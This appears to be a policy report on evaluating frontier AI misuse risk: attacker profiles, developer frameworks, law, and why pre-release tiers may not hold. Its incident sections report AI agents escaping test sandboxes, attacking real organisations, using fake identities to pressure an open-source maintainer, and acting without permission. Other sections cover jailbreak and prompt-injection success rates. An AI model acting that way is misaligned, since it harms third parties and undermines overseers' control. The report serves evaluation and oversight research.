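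The burden on defenders and researchers belongs in *C*. A developer can reduce it by approving more of them faster, whereas moving the model down a tier would help attackers just as much. If good access programmes make *C* smaller, the rule also lets a developer choose the higher tier on weaker evidence.

### Describing the attacker

The realistic-attacker standard depends on how well the attacker is described, and many descriptions are vague. Zhang collected them from the frameworks of 12 developers. Magic, an AI coding company, gave an unusually specific one for cyberattacks: someone with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia didn't describe an attacker at all.

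When attackers are labelled vaguely, evaluators have to guess at basic choices about the test. Zhang asks, for instance, whether 5 or 100 attempts per task better reflects the time and money an attacker has. He proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five bands. Most of the attributes translate directly into a choice about the test.

| Attribute | Lowest band | Highest band | What it helps evaluators decide |
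|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Writes prompts in an ordinary chat service | Invents new methods | Whether to stop at jailbreaks or also build scaffolds and fine-tune |
| Knowledge of the subject | None | Mastery | Which steps to give the model as hints, because the attacker could already do them |
| Organisation | One person or a very small cluster | An institution of 100 people or more | Whether to divide the work among testers over many sessions |
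| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | Which tools and equipment to provide |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | How much to spend on the test |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months | How long to test, including time to learn the set-up |

The second-highest band of technical skill covers people who can change a model's weights. If an evaluator assumes an attacker in this band but tests only with prompts, anyone who reads the profile can see that the method was wrong.

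Zhang based the money bands on what past attackers spent. In a study of 40 jihadist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The attacks of September 11 cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Zhang puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning, of the kind OpenAI tried on gpt-oss, in the $1 million to $10 million band, and very few of these past plots cost anywhere near that much.

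OpenAI's imagined attacker was much richer than a typical terrorist cell. That doesn't make the test excessive, because a single attack by a rare, well-funded group could do enormous harm. The records also describe attacks planned without today's AI.

The evidence for the time bands is weaker. For physical attacks, Zhang used records of how long terrorists spent planning, which were available for only 272 of 1,360 cases. For cyberattacks, he used the time intruders spent inside a network before someone noticed them, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. That measure leaves out preparation before the break-in. Zhang treats both sets of figures as rough proxies.

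Filling in the profile still takes judgement. Zhang, for example, puts a criminal group of five that rents its infrastructure in the band for attackers who own and control their equipment. The band below, for people who depend on access that somebody else can revoke, arguably fits better. His bands come mainly from existing research on terrorism and cybercrime, so we don't yet know whether separate teams would fill in the profile the same way, or whether doing so would make their results easier to compare. Even so, writing the profile before testing would make it harder to change the imagined attacker after a disappointing result.

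### One model and three attackers

Suppose the developer of the invented model adds a top tier for scores of 70 or more, and then tests the open and hosted versions against three attackers. The novice works alone for a week with less than $1,000 and no background in hacking. The funded group has a dozen people, three months and $500,000, and one member can fine-tune models. The state has hundreds of specialists, its own training data, more than $10 million and as long as it needs.

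| Attacker | Open model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30, with an uncensored copy that somebody else made: lower tier | 20: lower tier |
| Funded group | 50, after fine-tuning: higher tier | 35, through the service: lower tier |
| State | 75, after extensive training: top tier | 75, if it steals the weights: top tier |

The open model falls into a different tier for each attacker, but a low tier for a weak attacker may not last. If the funded group publishes its retrained version, the novice can download it and reach 50 as well.

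The developer also needs to know what each attacker could do without the model, because a score only measures what the attacker and model can do together. Despite the state's high score, the model may be more dangerous in the funded group's hands. The state's specialists may already be able to break into the same targets, in which case the model mostly saves them time, while the funded group might succeed only with the model's help.

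### One tier or several?

A single tier is easier to understand and write into law. It also prevents a developer from advertising the result for novice attackers and leaving the result for state attackers in an appendix. But it hides which type of attacker led to the placement, and different attackers call for different safeguards. Filters on a hosted model's answers are meant for people who use the service, while encryption and access controls protect the weights from theft.

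Google DeepMind's framework already separates these groups. In the passage Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind reasons that the attackers who would gain the most help with biological and similar weapons have low to medium resources, and so are unlikely to be able to carry out a sophisticated theft of the weights. Stopping them requires strong filters more than security against the best hackers. That reasoning is sound as long as nobody more capable steals the weights and passes them on.

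A certificate with several tiers would therefore be more useful, if it lists the attacker, the kind of access and the test date for each tier. In the example, the state's score would determine how well the developer protects the hosted model's weights, and the funded group's score would determine how strict the filters need to be. If a law requires a single headline tier, the highest is the safest choice, because a developer could otherwise choose the attacker that gives the most favorable result.

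The certificate would need a separate entry for harm by a model acting on its own, based on the best performance evaluators could get from the model by any means.

### What developers promise

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated 12 published frameworks on how well they support the claim that the developer's elicitation matches the efforts of potential attackers. A perfect score required an argument that the tests would draw out at least as much capability as attackers could with their resources, along with details such as the computing power used for fine-tuning.

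| Developer | Score for matching attackers' elicitation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | 75% |
| G42, Google DeepMind, Meta | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% |
| Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 0% |

Magic's zero is striking because Magic gave one of the most detailed descriptions of an attacker. A developer can specify the attacker it is worried about without committing to test as hard as that attacker would.

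The scores describe written promises, and actual testing may be better or worse. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. SaferAI rated Anthropic on a policy that Anthropic has since replaced.

A good match between tests and attackers can also go out of date. OpenAI scored 90% for matching attackers but zero for committing to repeat its tests at regular intervals. Anthropic scored 100% on regular testing, and Naver scored 90% because it promised to test every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Ten of the 12 frameworks, all except Google DeepMind's and Meta's, scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside the company, such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation. Meta's framework notes that money may become less of a barrier to misuse over time.

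### What the law requires

Laws in this area mostly require developers to publish or document what they do. California's Senate Bill 53 covers both the models a company releases and those it uses only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

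Developers may have a reason to stay vague about how thoroughly they will test. A company that spends only $10,000 and a weekend on testing is easy to catch if it promised to match the efforts of an attacker with $1 million and three months, but much harder to catch if it promised only "realistic" elicitation.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, so the regulator can object to what the framework says as well as to a developer's failure to follow it. Zhang also lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws that are beginning to require safety policies and information about testing. He finds that governments have so far concentrated on transparency and largely left the technical methods to developers.

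How much audits help would depend on what the auditors check. In the policy SaferAI rated, Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers could confirm that the company ran the tests it had promised without checking whether an attacker would have got more out of the model than the testers did.

Zhang proposes a more demanding audit in two stages. An independent body would first check that a developer's policy describes its attackers by all six attributes. Each time the developer released a frontier model, the auditors would check that the developer's tests matched those descriptions. A public register would record the descriptions, with hazardous details removed, before anyone knew the test results. This would expose a mismatch between the attacker described and the test, but the auditors would still need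 enough expertise to recognise a weak attempt at fine-tuning.

The US federal government has a testing framework that outsiders can't assess. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework for these tests by the beginning of August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part.

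OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the government tested Astra the way a novice, a criminal group or a foreign state might use it.

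## Does a tier assigned before release hold in real use?

Evaluators test one version of a model, at one point in time, on stand-ins for the real targets. Anyone who relies on the resulting tier assumes that the results carry over to real use. They may not, for four main reasons:

- The proxy task may be easier or harder than the real one.
- Customers may get a version with different safeguards, tools or instructions from the one that evaluators tested.
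- After release, attackers may find better methods and tools, or the price of using the model may fall.
- Evaluators run a model hundreds or thousands of times, while its users may run it billions of times.

A test score can overstate or understate the danger in real use. The invented hacking model's score of 50 exercises overstates it if defenders at real hospitals would notice most of the model's attempts, and understates it if somebody publishes a better scaffold a month after release.

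### Written biology tests and laboratory work

The clearest evidence that tests can overstate danger comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

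The researchers gave 77 participants access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups had goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no technical instructions, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the trial's main measure. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the result doesn't show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters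 or more than doubled it.

The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they added afterwards, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so this is weak evidence of a modest benefit.

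The same models did far better in written evaluations. Hong and colleagues chose them partly for their scores on ProtocolQA and a virology test. One of the models, Claude Opus 4, had greatly improved people's plans in Anthropic's own biological-weapons trial. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what any study measured and which claims that measurement supports. Anthropic's trial measured the quality of written plans, and a good plan is only part of what a novice needs.

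Participants' chat logs suggest why the help was limited. On the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, mistakes that a novice may not recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. An expert taking a written test has none of these problems, so written scores can be a poor guide to how much the same model will help a beginner.

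Hong and colleagues rightly warn against treating the trial as a worst case. Participants worked alone for four hours a day and weren't allowed to study at home, whereas a determined group could work for longer and recruit someone with laboratory experience. The models were also from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, since participants didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project.

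Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The precautionary High placements in biology may overstate how much a model helps a novice, and only new laboratory trials can show by how much.

### A practice network and a real one

A simulated network is the closest thing to a laboratory trial in hacking. In AISI's The Last Ones, the 32-step range described earlier, a model tries to steal data from a protected database inside a company. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the steps include exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving from one machine to the next and analysing software without its source code. AISI groups the steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each one reached.

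Models went from partial progress to full completion in 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News* reports that in AISI's May update, Claude Mythos completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in about 3 of 10. These figures are second-hand, and six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

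The range tests whether a model can keep a long attack going, which separate puzzles can't test. But AISI built it with a route to the database, and a real network might not have one that the model can use. The listed steps don't include tricking employees, a common way into real organisations. AISI also scores runs by milestones, so a model that set off every alarm would score as well as an undetected one that reached the same milestones.

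Detection could greatly reduce an attacker's success rate. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then shut the attacker out, only about 19% of attacks that would otherwise succeed would reach the end. A model that completes the undefended range 60% of the time would then succeed about 12% of the time. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.6 took over two undefended practice networks. One imitated a technology company with about 20 machines, and its weaknesses included default and reused passwords. This shows skill at attacking neglected networks, but it is little evidence of how the agents would perform against well-defended ones.

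### What the 2026 incidents show

Several models attacked real systems in 2026 without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how, in July, several OpenAI models used a zero-day vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages during the test and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

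OpenAI hadn't yet rated any model Critical, and its most capable released models at the time, the GPT-5.6 family, were rated High. In the intrusion, hundreds of agents running on models without a Critical rating worked together to carry out a serious attack on a real company. This doesn't prove that the models met the definition of Critical. However, an evaluator who tests one agent at a time could easily underestimate what a large group can do.

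Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened in tests built by the same partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

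These incidents are strong evidence that skill on practice targets carries over to some real ones, but they don't show how often it would. Nobody chose the organisations as a fair sample, and we hear about them because the attacks worked. A model looking for any way to finish a task can also pick the weakest target it finds, whereas a criminal who wants to get into a particular hospital has to get past that hospital's defences.

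AISI's incident the same month is more useful for estimating rates because AISI reported the failures as well. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted challenges on two simulated networks, with live internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Number of actions |
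|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

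GPT-5.6 Sol was in the High tier for hacking. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds don't help predict what Mythos 5 would do in a hacking test. The incident is better evidence of the models' propensities than of their capabilities, because they attempted things nobody had asked for and mostly failed.

The rates in the table shouldn't be applied to ordinary use. Some task instructions wrongly led the agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, though AISI saw the same behaviour in runs with correct instructions. OpenAI notes that the instructions named several systems as off limits but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI can't say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

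### The tested version and the released version

AISI's agents had live internet access, and AISI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. No customer could buy the models in that form. Similarly, OpenAI says Astra's results on recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine reflect Daybreak Blue, its access programme for approved defenders, and not the default product. In OpenAI's release tests, the default version completed very few requests to build an exploit, while the defenders' version completed most of them.

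Both sets of results are valid, but for different purposes. The unrestricted result is the right one for assigning the tier because it shows what the safeguards have to contain. If it is read as a description of the public product, though, it makes Astra look more dangerous than it is to most people. The default result shows what an ordinary user will get if the safeguards work, but treating it as a limit on what attackers can do assumes that none of them will get past the safeguards.

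The Hugging Face intrusion also happened without the usual protections. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack. This is somewhat reassuring about customers' use of the model, but a developer has to test models without those safeguards, and the damage happened during a test.

People outside the company can also end up with a less protected version of a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an Anthropic report on roughly 50,000 contractors who used its models without bioweapon filters. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody could review flagged conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

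Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many couldn't have screened out even the attackers described by CB-1, who have only basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic thinks that before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. Anthropic's tests of the released version would not have revealed this route. A developer that bases a tier on realistic attackers therefore has to count everyone with access, including staff, contractors and test partners.

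### When a model attacks without being asked

Published results about Astra's behaviour seem to contradict each other. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built simulated tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation where it happened, and put tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests that imitated the original set-up, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

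AISI's tests gave the opposite ranking. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that a pre-release Astra with its cyber classifiers off completed an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside the task's scope, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were simulated *supply-chain attacks*, which reach victims through software they trust. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission and carried on without it.

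Part of the difference may come from what each test counted. OpenAI counted attempts, while the AISI figures count completed attacks. The completion rate depends on both propensity and capability:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose one model attempts an attack in 60% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, so it completes an attack in 6% of runs. A second model attempts an attack in only 35% of runs but succeeds in 80% of those attempts, so it completes an attack in 28% of runs. The second model is more dangerous even though it attempts attacks less often. Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the gap in AISI's figures could reflect skill rather than how often each model attempts an attack.

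That can't fully reconcile the results, because Astra made no attempts in OpenAI's tests and must have made some in AISI's. The targets and instructions also differed, and Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of shortcut without learning a general rule. Unclear instructions don't explain everything either, because according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, Astra still went outside the task in a minority of cases when AISI stated the scope explicitly.

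Anthropic has found that instructions greatly affect whether a model tries to reach outside its sandbox. Its Siren test gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something useful left outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports results from more than 1,700 scenarios. Recent Claude models looked outside the sandbox or tried to leave it in 21–32% of them, but in about 2% or less when the instructions described the sandbox and its rules. They misused what they found in 0.6–1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

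According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, Mythos 5 still left the sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios after reading the rules. It was also the model behind most of AISI's incident, so Siren seems to detect a real difference between models. But the newer models said they might be in a test in 43–67% of scenarios, and Anthropic doesn't know whether they were cautious because of their training or because they suspected a test.

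OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in production. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. This surprised OpenAI, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being watched. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in production, so such tests may be better at ranking models than at predicting how often any one of them will misbehave.

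### How long can an attacker keep trying?

If a hosted model is in a high tier, its safeguards have to stop attackers who keep trying. Developers often measure this with an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that get a harmful response. Testing each request only once can make the safeguards look much stronger than they are.

VentureBeat reports on Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts.

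If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about eight attempts would have reached 78.6%. The actual rise was slower, which suggests that some attacks work quickly and others hardly ever work, as with pass@k.

Persistence also matters in jailbreaking, where the attacker is the user, unlike in prompt injection. Cisco, which sells security products, compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker rephrases the request, adds context or builds up to it gradually. The study tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

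| Model | Success rate with one prompt | Success rate over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 2.2–3.6% | 11.2–16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |

GPT-5.4 looks about as resistant as the Claude models when the attacker has one prompt, but clearly less resistant over a conversation. A developer choosing between them on single-prompt results alone would miss this difference.

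These rates also depend on how the answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three open-weight models. Translating requests into less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching, a crude method that typically looks for stock phrases of refusal. The success rate was 2.7% when another language model judged whether the answers were actually harmful and useful.

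In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each request 100 times with identical wording. Under the stricter judge, half of the requests got a harmful answer at least once. They recommend reporting how the chance of failure accumulates over repeated attempts, along with a clear definition of success. Even with such reporting, a count of jailbreaks doesn't measure how severe each one is. Anthropic points out that some produce only minor bad behaviour while others give access to a wide range of dangerous help, and that developers have no agreed scale for the difference.

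Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends changes to tests of this kind. Anthropic distinguishes them from capability tests because they measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company as saying that a model that handles the first message well “may respond inappropriately by the fifth”.

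Anthropic's alternative is to have another model play the user and react to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently each time. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one example, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative. The conversation looks harmful only when read as a whole. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Anthropic also wants developers to count unnecessary refusals, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

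Testing with a simulated user is a better measure than a single prompt, but the result still depends on how persistent and skilful that user is. A model that refuses for five messages may comply after fifty. In October, Anthropic said it had met a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks of its biological and chemical filters at least as well as all its outside bug hunters combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says it compared an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. Anthropic judged the comparison itself, but the approach lets the simulated attacker improve along with real ones.

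### Changes after release

A tier can go out of date because, as the title of a 2023 paper puts it, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Recent evidence supports this concern, although most of it compares tests under different conditions rather than following one released model over time. In hacking, Google's scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo and Z.ai's further training of GLM-5.2 both brought large gains. In biology, Hong and colleagues point to newer specialist systems that make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, one of the main weaknesses of the models in their trial. If a novice can combine a general model with such a system, the 1.4 estimate may already be too low.

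Attack costs also change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's successful attacks cost substantially less than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the testers assumed the same price per token. As costs fall, an attack that was once worthwhile only for a well-funded group may become worthwhile for a small one. A tier that was right when the developer assigned it might therefore be wrong a year later, even for the same attackers.

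Running a model many more times can expose behaviour that was too rare to appear in testing. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. At that rate, a test with 300 runs would have less than a 1% chance of including an incident, while a million runs would include about 21. The incidents all involved the same partner's faulty set-up, so the rate can't be used to forecast ordinary use. When Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, it found no others as severe.

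### When do developers test again?

A developer can correct an outdated tier only if something prompts it to repeat the tests. Published frameworks mostly rely on a fixed schedule or on changes to the developer's own models. For example, Naver tests every three months, and OpenAI conducts reviews at each stage of development.

Neither kind of trigger would catch a better scaffold that somebody else publishes the week after release. SaferAI found that few frameworks do much to track such outside changes. A developer could add triggers for them, such as a new public method that beats its own best result, a large fall in the cost per success, or a change in who can use the model. Publishing a model's weights changes who can use it, so for an open-weight model that last trigger means testing before publication.

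In 2026, incidents prompted much of this checking. Anthropic began searching its transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed an incident involving Hugging Face, and OpenAI turned that incident into a new test for Astra. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the problems with the company's own models partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI is also auditing its earlier tests for similar behaviour.

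Evaluators can easily miss the need to reconsider an earlier decision. AISI accepted the risk of giving models open internet access when they were less capable. It allowed newer models the same access and, by its own account, didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as their abilities grew.
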